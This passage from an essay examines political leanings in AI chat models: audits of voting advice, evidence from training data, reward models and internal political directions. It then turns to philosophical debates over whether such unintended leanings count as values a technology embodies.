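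Gemini could recommend the AfD too often without leaning towards it, because its advice also depends on its information about the parties. Suppose a voter is at 9 on an immigration scale where 11 is the strictest position, with the CDU/CSU at 8 and the AfD at 11. The CDU/CSU is the better match, but Gemini would recommend the AfD if it wrongly placed the CDU/CSU at 6. Atkinson and Saproza mention this possibility and add that the AfD may feature more heavily in the training data because it gets so much attention. The second explanation would fit the lack of recommendations for smaller parties.

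Mistaken beliefs about parties are plausible, since ChatGPT and Gemini often named the wrong party in a simpler test in Hungary. Liberties, a civil rights organisation, gave them five sets of opinions, each written to match one party in the 2026 election. Matching formulas are also an imperfect standard. *Hidden Distances* (2026) found that, in the Danish candidate test of 2026, changing the assumed spacing between answers such as "agree" and "strongly agree" altered which parties voters matched with.

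Even so, Gemini's advice would have pointed just over half of the German voters to a party closer to their views on the three issues than the one they had chosen, and about 12% to a party further away. The gain was largest for people with little interest in politics. The voters may have had good reasons to choose their party on other grounds.

### ChatGPT in people's own accounts

All these studies used artificial users. In the Princeton audit, the 160 participants lived in five states with close Senate races and installed a browser extension that put questions to ChatGPT for them in the last four days before the midterms. One question, for example, was whom to vote for in the Texas Senate race if the cost of living was the person's main concern. The extension asked each question four times, twice with ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations on and twice with it off. An Anthropic model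 and an OpenAI model rated the answers from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican side) without being told which answers had used memory.

Asking twice in each setting matters because ChatGPT's answer changes each time. The Algorithms+Elections Project found that an answer with memory and one without differed by 0.12 standard deviations more than two answers without memory did. On average, answers shifted towards the user's own side by 0.10 standard deviations, or a little less than 0.1 points on the seven-point scale.

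Such a small average could mean a barely noticeable shift for everyone or a large shift for a few people. The average would be the same if memory moved one answer in 36 by three points and left the rest unchanged. Some shifts were large. A Democrat in Michigan who cared most about protecting democracy got an answer rated 0 without memory, but with memory the answer recommended the Democratic candidate and was rated −3. The only two outright recommendations among the audit's 576 answers to requests for voting advice both came with memory on.

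The effect is far smaller than the one found when people told a model their party in a multiple-choice test. That makes sense, because ChatGPT had to infer these users' politics from past conversations and could write a full answer instead of picking an option. The researchers say the numbers are preliminary and may change. They also relied on AI judges, whose ratings may differ from human readers'.

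### How far country, task and scoring explain the differences

Bruinsma and colleagues suggest that models look centrist in Sweden and Democratic in the United States partly because Swedish politics is further to the left. That must be part of the explanation, but other European tests, including the German voting tool and Smartvote in Switzerland, have placed models left of the national centre. Differences between countries also can't explain why the same models fell on different sides in two Swiss tests.

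The task and the scoring seem to matter more. Two studies tested the same version of Gemini, 2.5 Pro. On the Political Compass, it was one of the furthest left of the 26 models Sakhawat tested. In the Swedish study, it was as far from the socialist Left Party as from the nationalist Sweden Democrats. The Political Compass required it to pick a side on every statement, whereas the Swedish prompts let it write balanced texts and often invited it to support whatever they proposed.

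A model's tendency to say yes affected several of the European results. It pulled the Swedish scores towards the middle, while a tendency to say no moved Grok and Mistral away from the left in Switzerland. Researchers could largely remove the problem by giving a model each proposal both as written and reversed, much as Debevc and colleagues reversed the answer options in the Political Compass. A model that wrote in favour of both leaving the EU and staying in it would then score zero.

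The American results are harder to attribute to the scoring method, because readers' ratings, the stances of essays and the vocabulary of models' texts all indicate a left lean, and these three measures have different weaknesses. Together they are evidence that models, at least those from 2024 and 2025, lean left of centre by default when writing about American politics. They do not show that the same models would favour the left when advising voters, a task that also requires knowing where the parties stand.

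## Where the leanings come from: evidence from training and from inside the models

A leaning with a known cause in training is hard to dismiss as a result of how a test was worded or scored. The possible causes are the text a model learns to predict, the examples and ratings used in fine-tuning, and the aims of that fine-tuning, such as honesty and avoiding harm.

### Training text

Meta blamed internet text for the leaning of language models. In *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks* (2023), Feng, Park and colleagues had already shown by experiment that training text can have this effect. They collected six similarly sized sets of text: left-wing, centrist and right-wing news, and posts from left-wing, right-wing and non-political Reddit forums. After filtering out hate speech, they further trained two older models, RoBERTa and GPT-2, on each set and compared the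 models' Political Compass scores before and after.

Left-wing text generally moved the models left, and right-wing text moved them right. In the most extreme case, left-wing Reddit posts moved RoBERTa's score on the 20-point social scale from 2.97 on the authoritarian side to 3.03 on the libertarian side. Most shifts were far smaller, and on average Reddit posts changed RoBERTa's social score by 1.60 points and news changed it by 0.64. Training for longer or on more text did not push the model to the extremes. For comparison, Röttger's team moved two chat models by about two points just by rewording one line of the prompt.

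The experiment is good evidence that text can cause a leaning, because the partisan text was the difference between the versions. It is weaker evidence about how current chat models got their leanings, because Feng's team added a concentrated dose of partisan text at the end, whereas developers normally mix political text with everything else. Before any extra training, the 14 models the team tested were spread over all four quadrants of the Political Compass, so not all of them started on the left. RoBERTa and its relatives were more authoritarian than the GPT models, possibly because they had learned more from books and less from the web.

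The extra training also affected tasks that don't ask for opinions. When the team trained versions of RoBERTa to detect hate speech, the left-leaning versions were one or two percentage points better at recognising it when the targets were Black people, and the right-leaning versions were slightly better when the targets were white people. In detecting misinformation, each side's models tended to be stricter with the other side's media.

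Most companies keep their training text secret, so Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues studied three families of models whose developers have published theirs (*What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, 2025). They took between 145,000 and 474,000 documents from each dataset and had two language models label them as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral.

| Dataset | Use | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Ratio |
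|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | Pre-training of OLMo 3 | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.8 |
| Dolmino 3 | Late pre-training of OLMo 3 | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.7 |
| RefinedWeb | Pre-training of Falcon 2 | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.3 |
| The Pile | Pre-training of Pythia | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.5 |
| SFT mix | Fine-tuning of OLMo 3 on example answers | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.3 |
| DPO mix | Fine-tuning of OLMo 3 on preferences | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.5 |

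Very little of the text is political, but left-leaning documents outnumber right-leaning ones in every dataset, and the imbalance is largest in the fine-tuning data. The exact ratios are uncertain. On a test set of news articles, the labelling models missed more left-leaning articles than right-leaning ones, so the true imbalance could be larger. They also labelled 14% of the neutral articles as partisan, and because nearly all documents in the datasets are neutral, even a much lower error rate could account for a good part of the documents counted as partisan. However, the researchers also classified news articles by the known leaning of the outlet, without using a language model, and again found more left-leaning than right-leaning articles in the three datasets they checked.

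Ceron and colleagues then compared the text with the models' answers on eight policy issues, including immigration, the welfare state and environmental protection. They scored the text on each issue as

stance = (documents in favour − documents against) / (documents in favour + documents against)

The researchers scored the models on the same scale as the training texts, from −1 to +1, using 239 statements from European voting-advice tools and 2,160 answers to each. The models' scores had an average correlation of 0.88 with those of the training texts. OLMo 3's base model already had a correlation of 0.92 with its main training text, and after fine-tuning on example answers, its correlation with those examples was 0.96. Most of the pattern therefore seems to be present before fine-tuning, although base models often answer such questions inconsistently.

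These correlations are weaker evidence than they look, because each rests on only eight issues. They also can't show that a model learned its stances from its own training text in particular, because the four pre-training datasets are so similar, with an average correlation of 0.96. If a model has a correlation of 0.92 with its own training text, and that text has a correlation of 0.96 with another dataset, the model's correlation with the other dataset must be at least 0.77. But nobody has rated a base model's answers, so training text is still the most plausible source of any leaning it has.

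### Example answers and preferences

In fine-tuning, a model usually learns first to imitate example answers. Preference tuning follows, in which it learns from pairs of answers, one of them marked as better. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) saved copies of four small Llama and Qwen models at many points in this process. They asked each copy 550 questions on 11 topics, including "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?" GPT-4o then classed the answers as supporting the topic, opposing it or neutral.

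Training on example answers quickly changed the models' stances. When a Llama model was trained on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with OpenAI's GPT-3.5, its share of neutral answers on immigration rose by 38 percentage points within the first tenth of training. When the same base model was trained on Alpaca, a synthetic collection of practical tasks, its share of answers in favour of immigration rose by 15 points. Both shifts match the training examples, since across the topics 72% of the relevant WildChat material was neutral and 67% of Alpaca's was supportive.

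People mostly use these datasets to teach a model to follow instructions, not to give it political views. A model trained on WildChat learns to answer like GPT-3.5, so one company's model can influence another's.

Preference tuning on two popular datasets changed the models less. Bhatia and colleagues call the change minimal, which is fair for abortion, where one of these datasets raised support by 5 to 11 points, depending on the training method. The description fits climate change less well, since two of the three methods raised support by 20 and 27 points. The changes were mostly small because the better and worse answers in these datasets usually differed in style or length and seldom took different sides.

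When the researchers made their own pairs of answers, one on each side of an issue, the results depended on the training method. A method called DPO raised one model's support for immigration by 53 points when the supportive answers were marked as better. An older method, PPO, left that support unchanged. PPO penalises a model for moving away from its starting point, and when the researchers weakened this penalty, the model's stances moved more.

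These results are some evidence against the popular explanation that the left lean comes from raters' own politics. A left-wing rater can pull a model left only by choosing between answers that differ politically, or that the rater thinks do. But the large companies have their own preference data, which may contain more such pairs than the public datasets do.

### Reversing a leaning on purpose

Developers can also change a leaning deliberately by fine-tuning. *POW* (2025) reports that Rozado, who found 23 of 24 models left of centre in a 2024 study, also shifted models' answers by fine-tuning them on politically aligned data. A modest amount of such training can make a model lean right.

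A left lean can be reversed easily, so it is not an unavoidable feature of the technology. This does not show that fine-tuning caused the lean, because one that came entirely from pre-training could be just as easy to reverse.

A model can score as right-wing on a quiz without being right-wing in everything it writes. Gab's Arya, for example, was much less conservative in its written answers than on quizzes. This may also explain why xAI seems to have found changing a model's politics harder than Rozado did. Changing a model's quiz answers is easier than changing a general chatbot's politics across every subject people ask about.

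### Truthfulness as a cause

Models may lean left because their makers train them to be accurate. *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (2025) suggests that training text reflects expert consensus, which agrees with progressive views on various issues. Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) tested this idea most directly in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, which studied reward models. Developers use reward models to score answers in place of human raters during preference tuning.

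The researchers began with three published reward models, which other teams had trained on people's general preferences. They had GPT-3.5 write 13,855 pairs of statements, each with a left-leaning and a right-leaning view on the same topic. All three reward models gave the left-leaning statements higher scores on average.

To isolate the effect of truthfulness, the researchers then trained new reward models only to score true statements above false ones. They used four datasets: science questions, claims checked against Wikipedia, questions that tend to attract false answers, and a set of obvious facts and falsehoods written by other models. They trained Pythia base models of three sizes on each dataset. In 11 of the 12 combinations, the left-leaning political statements scored higher on average than the right-leaning ones, and the gap was usually larger for the larger models.

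Reward scores have no natural unit, so the size of the effect is hard to judge, and comparing topics is more informative. Fulay and colleagues estimated an overall effect and an adjustment for each topic, and each figure below is the sum of the two. A negative figure means that left-leaning statements scored higher. The two columns are for different models, which use different scales, so only comparisons within a column are meaningful.

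| Topic | Reward models trained on general preferences | Reward models trained only on truthfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Labour unions | −0.67 | −0.23 |
| LGBTQ+ rights | −0.54 | −0.12 |
| Immigration | −0.35 | −0.10 |
| Climate change | −1.37 | −0.07 |
| Healthcare | −0.54 | +0.02 |
| Taxation | +0.13 | +0.03 |
| Death penalty | −0.48 | +0.15 |

Truth alone does not easily explain why left-leaning statements scored higher. If they scored higher because they are more often true, the gap should be largest on the most factual subjects. But in the models trained on truthfulness, the gap was more than three times as large for labour unions as for climate change. On the death penalty, which is more a moral question than a factual one, right-leaning statements scored higher.

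Fulay and colleagues tested two other explanations for the left lean. The first was that the truthfulness datasets contained political material. They found political content in about 2% of one dataset and less than 1% of the others, and the lean remained after they removed it. The second was that the models had picked up on style. For example, if false statements and right-leaning ones both use "not" more often, a model could learn to penalise the word. To test this, they trained a very simple model that could only use sequences of up to three words. It showed a similar lean on the generated facts but not on the other three datasets, so style may explain only the first result.

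The 12 combinations all used Pythia models and the same political statements, so at least two causes remain possible. One is pre-training. Ceron and colleagues found about 2.5 left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one in The Pile, the text on which the Pythia models trained. A base model may have learned to associate left-leaning statements with reliable sources, and truthfulness training may then have strengthened the association. GPT-3.5 may also have written the left-leaning statements more persuasively than the right-leaning ones.

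### The claim that a left lean is inevitable

In *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models*, Thilo Hagendorff of the University of Stuttgart cites Fulay's result to support a much bolder claim, that any model trained to be harmless and honest must lean left.

Hagendorff's argument about harm draws on research in moral psychology, which finds that liberals base their moral judgments mainly on avoiding harm and on fairness, while conservatives give more weight than liberals do to loyalty, authority and sanctity. In their guidelines, developers tell models to avoid harm and discrimination but don't tell them to respect authority or tradition, so a model that follows the guidelines will share more of its moral priorities with liberals. He also argues that a truthful model follows the scientific evidence, which the far right rejects more often on subjects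 such as climate change and vaccines. He concludes that "bias" is the wrong word, and that researchers who want to remove it are in effect arguing against making models safe and honest.

The argument is partly plausible, because a model that won't demean transgender people or deny climate change will disagree with some people on the right more often than with people on the left. But there are several reasons to doubt that such rules must produce a left lean in general, as the argument requires.

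The evidence conflicts on when in training the leaning arises. Hagendorff attributes it to fine-tuning and doubts that models simply absorb it from internet text. Ceron's team later found that base models' stances already pointed mostly the same way as those of fine-tuned models. Harmlessness training can't have caused a leaning that was already there, though it may have strengthened it.

Harmlessness also doesn't determine which side a model should take. Opponents of abortion think it harms a child, and opponents of high taxes think they harm workers and businesses. To get a left-wing answer from a rule against harm, somebody has to decide which harms count or how much each one matters. Hagendorff's evidence that left-wing governments tend to have better records on health, inequality and emissions doesn't show that a harmless model has to lean left, because a model can avoid causing harm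 in a conversation without endorsing the government with the best health record.

Similarly, honesty requires a model to accept that human activity is warming the climate, but not to support a particular carbon tax. Expert opinion doesn't always favour the left either. For example, many economists are sceptical of rent control.

Some existing models are also counterexamples to Hagendorff's claim that a left lean is "inevitable". Gemini nearly always presented both sides in the Washington Post's test. In Brookings' tests, Gemini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 repeatedly refused to answer two political quizzes. A balanced answer or a refusal can be both harmless and honest, so training a model to be harmless and honest doesn't force it to take the left's side. This holds even if, as Hagendorff could reply, Gemini still leans left when it has to pick an option.

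Hagendorff also rejects balance as an aim, calling neutrality "neither feasible nor desirable" and warning against giving equal weight to views that can perpetuate harm or misinformation. That is a reasonable objection to balance between truth and falsehood, but it is much less persuasive on questions such as how high the minimum wage should be, where reasonable people can agree on the facts and still disagree about the answer.

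### Finding a political direction inside a model

Researchers can also look for political information inside a model instead of inferring it from answers. As a model processes text, each of its layers produces long lists of numbers called activations. Kim, Evans and Schein (2025), in *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, looked for a pattern in the activations that tracks how liberal or conservative a speaker is. They worked with three open chat models, including Llama 2, in four steps:

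1. They prompted the model to write a statement by each of 552 American politicians, the lawmakers of the 2019–2021 Congress and the president.
2. They recorded the activations of each of the model's attention heads, small components that combine information from different parts of the text. Llama 2 has 1,024 of them.
3. For each head, they fitted a set of weights, known as a probe, to predict the politician's score on DW-NOMINATE, a scale based on voting records that runs from −1 (most liberal) to +1 (most conservative).
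4. They tested the probe on politicians whose scores they had not used to fit it.

The probe is just a weighted sum:

predicted score = θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂ + … + θₙxₙ

The x's are the head's activations and the θ's are the fitted weights. The weights define a direction, and moving the activations along it raises the predicted score. For Llama 2, the best head's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.85 with the real scores, compared with about 0.15 when the researchers shuffled the scores.

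To test whether this result came only from memorised facts about famous politicians, Kim and colleagues prompted the models to write as each of 400 news outlets and applied the same probes without refitting them. The predictions from the best attention heads had rank correlations of 0.72 to 0.80 with ratings of the outlets' political slant, so the direction seems to represent something more general than individual politicians.

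They then used the direction to change what the models wrote. While a model was generating an essay, they shifted its activations:

new activations = old activations + α × σ × θ

Here θ is the list of weights, σ is the usual spread of the activations, and α sets the strength. Negative values of α made the essays more liberal, and positive values made them more conservative. This worked on all nine issues tested, though more reliably on some than on others. When α was above 30 or below −30, the text became incoherent or incomplete.

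### Representing a view and favouring it

A direction of this kind is evidence that the model represents political viewpoints, not that it prefers one. To predict the next word in a senator's speech, a model needs information about how Republicans and Democrats talk. A balanced model would also need that information, so finding it can't show which side the model favours. To learn that, researchers need evidence of what the model does by default, such as the consistent choices that Mazeika's team looked for.

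In *The Amplifying Mirror*, Tam (2026) used 190,491 tweets by members of Congress to find a partisan direction in the fine-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B. Given a random tweet from each party, a probe using this direction scored the Republican's tweet as more Republican about 94% of the time. But when Tam asked the model directly for the party of a tweet's author, it was right only 64% of the time. Information can therefore be present in a model without reliably affecting its answers.

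Tam pushed the model along this direction as it completed a sentence about raising the minimum wage to $15. Pushed left, the model cited a study by the Economic Policy Institute on the benefits for workers. Pushed right, it cited one by the libertarian Cato Institute on the costs to families. It also invented quotations and attributed them to real politicians. The direction thus seems to carry information about who usually argues for what. The method sometimes failed. When Tam pushed the model right on repealing Obamacare, it listed medical organisations that opposed repeal.

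If the model's own leaning were located in this direction, removing the direction should make its text neutral. Removing it did turn a sentence about Bernie Sanders into a plain biographical description, but the model still called Medicare for All "a step back for patient care" and criticised the repeal of Obamacare. Tam suggests that a leaning may be spread throughout the model, or that one direction can't capture all of the model's partisan information. Hu, Yang and colleagues point out in *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models* that a single left–right direction can also mix up separate concepts.

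A second study, *The Neutral Mask* (Tam, 2026), compared the base and fine-tuned versions of the same model on 84 unfinished sentences. The base model took different sides on different subjects, writing that abortion access should be "a right, not a privilege" and that Medicare for All would "be a disaster for the American people". The fine-tuned model answered every political prompt with a balanced summary. Fine-tuning made this model's text more neutral, whereas Santurkar's team found that it moved OpenAI's models closer to liberals on polls. The two results are compatible because a poll does not let a model summarise both sides.

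The fine-tuned model's average score on the partisan direction was slightly Republican, although its text was neutral. Tam traced about two-thirds of this score to a constant that reflects the average tweet in the data. Much of the rest came from a formal style with numbered points, which was more common in the Republicans' tweets. Treating the score as the model's opinion would therefore have mislabeled a neutral model as conservative.

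Small pushes along individual political features changed what the base model wrote but left the fine-tuned model's text balanced. Tam concludes that fine-tuning cut the connection between the partisan information and the text without deleting the information. "Cut" seems too strong, since in *The Amplifying Mirror* the same fine-tuned model produced partisan text when Tam pushed it along the whole direction. At equal strength, the features moved the partisan score at most an eighth as far as the whole direction did. It would be safer to conclude that fine-tuning made the model harder to push. Both studies cover just one small model.

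### What people chose

Each of these causes involves human decisions, but most of those decisions are not about politics, so developers can end up with left-leaning data without seeking it. Most of the political text leaned left in all four pre-training datasets, despite their different sources and filters, so ordinary filtering seems to have little effect on the imbalance. To remove it, a developer would have to sort documents by their politics, which would be a more political decision than leaving them alone. Ceron and colleagues want developers to document what their data contains, but do not recommend an equal balance.

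Developers choose fine-tuning material to teach a model to be useful, and an engineer could choose both the dataset and the training method without thinking about immigration. But a model fine-tuned on Alpaca supports immigration more often than one fine-tuned on WildChat, and a model trained with DPO may move further towards whatever its preference data favours than one trained with PPO.

Rules about harm come closest to a political choice, because developers have to decide which harms count. But a developer can forbid a model to demean people without wanting it to favour one party on taxes or gun control. It is less clear how much these rules contribute to the overall leaning than how much text or example answers do. Fulay's team trained models on truthfulness alone and measured the political result, and a similar experiment with harmlessness alone could measure the effect of rules about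 harm.

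## Whether a leaning nobody intended counts as an embodied value

Even if researchers traced ChatGPT's leaning back to particular web pages and ratings, they would not know whether it is a value that ChatGPT embodies or just a side effect of how OpenAI built it. That depends on what it takes for a thing to embody a value. Philosophers of technology disagree mainly about whether the designers must have intended the value, though a few deny that things can embody values at all.

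None of their accounts applies directly to "leaning left", which isn't the name of a value. A left-leaning model might embody values that people on the left emphasise, such as economic equality, or it might embody partiality, which is a disvalue (the opposite of a value) to anyone who wants a neutral tool. The same quiz answers fit both descriptions. Partiality is the more useful description for ChatGPT, because OpenAI says it aims for even-handedness and complaints about ChatGPT are mostly that it lacks this. For Grok and Arya, whose developers wanted them further right, the question is whether they embody conservative values.

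### The intentional-history account

Van de Poel and his fellow philosopher Peter Kroes hold that an artifact x embodies a value V if

the designed properties of x can contribute to V because its designers designed x for V

For a product to embody a value, its designers must have aimed at that value, proper use of the product must contribute to it, and the designers' aim must explain that contribution. A product that turns out to be safe for reasons unrelated to its designers' efforts doesn't embody safety, even if they wanted it to be safe.

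The definition rests on the idea that a value gives people a reason to admire, use or protect a thing, and that this reason must come from the thing itself. Someone who has promised a painting to a friend has a reason to protect it from theft, but the reason comes from the promise. Van de Poel thinks that with both intended and realized values, the reason can likewise come from outside the thing. Good intentions belong to the designers, and one fatal crash doesn't prove a self-driving car unsafe, because freak circumstances may have caused it.

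He tests the definition on four cases:

| Artifact | Did the designers aim at the value or disvalue? | Does use contribute to it? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sea dike | Yes, at safety | Yes | Embodies safety |
| Bread knife | No, not at killing | It can | Does not embody killing |
| Badly designed pacemaker | Yes, at well-being | No | Does not embody well-being |
| Recommender system that feeds echo chambers | No, not at untruth or disrespect | Yes, systematically | Does not embody untruth or disrespect |

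The recommender system is the case most like ChatGPT's leaning, and also the hardest one for the definition. Van de Poel concedes that his verdict may seem mistaken, since the harm is systematic and comes from the system itself. He answers that the recommender fails to embody certain positive values. He adds that once a disvalue occurs systematically, designers can no longer excuse it by saying they had no bad intentions, and they acquire a duty to redesign the system and aim at the opposite value.

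By the same reasoning, to the extent that ChatGPT leans, it fails to embody even-handedness rather than embodying partiality. This is close to what OpenAI meant by "bugs, not features", but it does not excuse the company, because somebody ought to fix a known bug. How strong that duty is depends on how much harm the leaning does, and people disagree about that.

### Systems that learn their values

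Van de Poel distinguishes AI agents that designers build top-down, from a chosen ethical theory or set of values, from agents that learn bottom-up from their surroundings. He argues that bottom-up agents start with no embodied values and may pick up disvalues as easily as values. A learning system can also "disembody" a value its designers built in, by adapting until it no longer serves that value.

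Language models are made partly bottom-up and partly top-down. Pre-training is bottom-up, so on this account a base model embodies no political values, whatever its training text contained. Fine-tuning from written guidelines is closer to top-down. If Ceron and colleagues are right that base models already take much the same stances as fine-tuned ones, a model could give the same answer about immigration before and after fine-tuning, yet the answer could express an embodied value only afterwards, and only if the developer had aimed at it. This is odd but consistent with the account, which is about where a behaviour came from as well as what the behaviour is.

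Van de Poel also applies his definition to whole systems, including the people who run them and the rules they follow. A system embodies a value if it contributes to that value because of components that somebody designed for that value. A chat product can therefore embody even-handedness even though its model leans, if other parts, such as the system prompt, correct the leaning. Gemini may be an example, since its written answers are balanced but it leans left on forced-choice questions.

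### Klenk's objections

The philosopher Michael Klenk, who named the intentional-history account, objects that people often can't find out what designers intended. Nobody can observe an intention directly. Documents help, but the finished object is a poor guide because two makers can produce identical objects with different aims. For example, a designer may choose wood because it is cheap, local or pleasant to touch.

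This worry is more than theoretical for open models, because anyone can copy them. Suppose a company releases a model it wanted to be neutral, and a campaign group releases an exact copy because it likes the model's left-leaning answers. The two would answer every question alike, yet on the intentional-history account only the group's version could embody the leaning. Van de Poel accepts that physically identical objects can embody different values if their makers have different plans for their use. That view is reasonable for assigning responsibility, but much less helpful to a buyer who wants to know how a model will behave. The American order against "woke AI" has a similar difficulty, because its ban covers only ideological judgments that developers encode intentionally.

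Klenk also objects that if embodied values depended on the history of an object's design, they could never change. Yet people often give objects new purposes, as when they play religious sermons on portable cassette players or turn ordinary cars into low-riders. Van de Poel can reply that users redesign a thing when they develop a new way of using it and pass that use on to others. The objection also has less force for chat models, because developers replace them so often. It applies best to a model that stays the same while society changes. For example, a model whose answers favour legal marijuana is reformist until the law changes and conventional afterwards.

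### The affordance account

Klenk's alternative relies on affordances, a term from the psychologist James Gibson for what an object allows someone to do. A chair affords sitting, though not to someone too small to climb onto it. In Klenk's definition, an artifact x embodies a value V if and only if

x affords an ability A to a set of people S in conditions C, and there is reason to respond positively to A (for a value) or negatively (for a disvalue)

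Designers' intentions play no part in this. Nor does actual use, since a rifle on an uninhabited planet still affords killing.

Van de Poel's main argument against dropping intentions is that artifacts would then embody far too many values. A bread knife would embody killing, because people can kill with it. Klenk responds by grading affordances according to how many people would have the ability, how likely they would be to succeed if they tried, and how normal the circumstances are. He discusses a comic film about a murderer who takes many years to kill someone with a spoon. A spoon does afford killing, but only in absurd circumstances, so it has little or none of an assault rifle's disvalue. Klenk admits that "normal" has no definition independent of people's practical interests.

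This answer, which grades uses by how easy and normal they are, works better for spoons than for chat models. GPT-4o mini argued for either side of most issues when Röttger and colleagues told it to, and anyone who can type can get it to do the same in normal circumstances. The grading therefore rules out very little for a chat model, so van de Poel's worry about too many values is more serious for a chat model than for a knife.

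Klenk's definition of an affordance does not capture well what distinguishes a leaning model, which is how it responds when nobody asks for a side. Under this definition, an affordance makes an outcome more likely for someone who is trying to bring it about. But a person who asks for a blog post about gender-inclusive language, and gets one in favour of it, may not have been trying to argue for anything.

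Tollon (2021), in *Artifacts and affordances*, extends Klenk's account by arguing that affordances differ in how meaningful they are to a person. Two walkers may see the same path, one as a way out of the forest and the other as the way home. Affordances also differ in force, which is how strongly an object invites or demands an action, given human psychology. His example of designing for people's psychology is Britain's switch to pension plans that enrol workers unless they opt out. The switch raised participation among eligible private-sector workers by 37%, although everyone could still choose either way.

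A chat model's default answer may work like automatic enrolment, because users can ask for the other side of an argument but many will keep the first draft. On Tollon's version of the account, ChatGPT embodies partiality to the extent that its default answers push people towards one side in ordinary use. That extent is probably small, because GPT-5.5's leaning was mild when it had room to write a full answer. But the studies of leanings mostly measured what models write, not what people did with the text, so how strongly default answers influence people is largely unknown.

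The affordance account still depends partly on political judgments, because an affordance counts as a disvalue only if there is reason to oppose it. People who think the left is right about most things may see little reason to oppose a mild push in its direction. They could still object to a company having that much influence over how millions of people write about politics.

### Artifacts without values

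The philosopher Joseph Pitt rejects both accounts. His neutrality thesis is that technological artifacts "do not have, have embedded in them, or contain values". According to the philosopher Heyndels, explicit defences of this position are rare, and Pitt is the clear exception.

In *Is Technology Value-Neutral?*, Miller reconstructs Pitt's argument that artifacts don't embody values in any interesting sense, because if they did, people could identify those values by examining the artifacts, and they can't. Pitt discusses the low bridges over Long Island parkways, which the planner Robert Moses supposedly designed to keep out buses carrying Black passengers (historians dispute the story). Pitt asks where the racism is supposed to be, given that the blueprints contain measurements and the finished bridges contain bricks and stones.

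One could ask the same about the numbers inside GPT-5. Research on language models' internals gives Pitt some support so far, because the political directions that Kim's team and Tam found carry information about both sides without showing which one the model favours.

Miller replies that people can identify an artifact's values from its effects and the reasons behind its features, as well as from its material. Unintended effects can be especially revealing. Early colour film captured light skin well and dark skin badly, and technicians calibrated colours with a standard card showing a white woman. The manufacturers may never have meant to exclude anyone, but the film reflected whom they thought of as customers. The models that matched older people's opinions poorly may be a parallel case. But base models, which had no raters, also matched them poorly, so an effect can reflect only which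 text was easy to collect.

Miller also offers a stricter test. An artifact embodies a value if it performs a value-laden function, needs certain physical features to perform it well, and has no other reasonable justification for those features. City benches with high dividers between the seats pass, since the dividers keep homeless people from lying down and, on his account, serve no other purpose. ChatGPT's leaning does not pass, because the text and ratings that probably produced it have another obvious justification, which is that they make the model useful. ChatGPT could still embody a political value, because Miller presents passing the test as sufficient for embodying a value, not necessary.

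### Systems that rank options

Pitt defines a value as an endorsement of a preferred state of affairs that motivates action. Swoboda and Lauwaert (2024) use this definition to argue against him in *Can Artificial Intelligence Embody Moral Values?*. Unlike a bridge, which has no preferences and makes no decisions, an AI agent ranks the available options and acts on the ranking, so it can do what Pitt thinks values do.

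Swoboda and Lauwaert support the argument with experiments by Alexander Pan and colleagues, who had AI agents play 134 text-based adventure games. Some of the agents had an "artificial conscience", a language model fine-tuned on people's moral judgments that scored every possible action for immorality. In Swoboda and Lauwaert's illustration, putting a book back on a shop's shelf scores −1 and stealing it scores +2. A higher score lowers the reward the agent expects from an action, making the agent less likely to choose it. The agent with a conscience behaved better than the same kind of agent without one on 10 of 13 ethical measures, but worse on deception, betrayal and trespassing.

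Pan's team built the conscience on purpose. Swoboda and Lauwaert think such an intention strengthens the case that a system embodies a value, but they do not consider it necessary. A model could therefore embody political values that nobody intended. Forced-choice tests are the most direct evidence of how a model ranks political options. When OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol picked the Democrat in nearly every race in Convovo's test, it was in effect ranking the candidates by party or by something closely related to party.

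A system needs more than a ranking to embody a value. Swoboda and Lauwaert agree with the philosopher James Moor that a cash machine does not embody honesty just because it displays the correct balance. It would need some internal representation of honesty that guides its choices. Nobody has shown that GPT-6.1 Sol has an internal representation of a partisan preference that guides its choices. The argument is also about agents and moral values such as fairness, so applying it to a chat model's party preferences is an extrapolation.

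### Values that stay with people

Some scholars of science and technology think values are found in people rather than in code. On their co-production view, technology and society shape each other, and people attribute values to a system because of what it does and what that means to them. "AI" can mean a program or a wider system that includes the people around it, and these scholars think only the wider system has much to do with values.

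Their best example is a study of online advertising by Anja Lambrecht and Catherine Tucker. A gender-neutral advertisement for jobs in science and engineering reached fewer women than men. The program that placed the advertisement had no instruction to favour men. It sold advertising space by auction, and other advertisers were paying more to reach young women, so it cost more to show them the job advertisement. The program produced the disparity only in combination with other advertisers' preferences.

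They also ask what happened to the value of "defending Israeli lives" when Hamas found a way to get rockets past Israel's Iron Dome defence system. The code hadn't changed, so it would be strange to claim that it had lost a value. They conclude that the value was never in the code. Van de Poel could reply that a dike still embodies safety if someone leaves a gate open, but a new kind of attack is more like a flood higher than the dike's builders planned for.

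The co-production view explains well why the same model can be centrist in Sweden and close to the Democrats in the United States, since the difference lies partly in the two countries' politics. The view is less helpful in explaining where the model's answers come from. In the advertising case, changing the advertisers' behaviour would have changed the result. By contrast, a language model that favours higher taxes will still do so if people stop calling that position left-wing. Training produced that tendency, and a developer can change it with more training.

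### Accidental factors and kinds of bias

Two other frameworks can describe unintended effects without a settled definition of "embody". In *From Moral Agents to Moral Factors*, Brey (2014) calls anything that helps to produce a moral outcome a moral factor, and separates intentional factors from accidental ones. A speed bump and a pothole may slow traffic equally, but only the speed bump is an intentional factor in road safety. If ChatGPT's leaning influences political debate, it would be an accidental factor. Accidental factors can still be important, since a council that knows about a pothole can be at fault for leaving it there.

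In the 1990s, Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum classified bias in computer systems by its origin. Preexisting bias comes from society or individuals, and can enter a system deliberately or despite good intentions. Technical bias comes from the limitations of the tools. Emergent bias appears in use, when users or circumstances differ from those the designers planned for.

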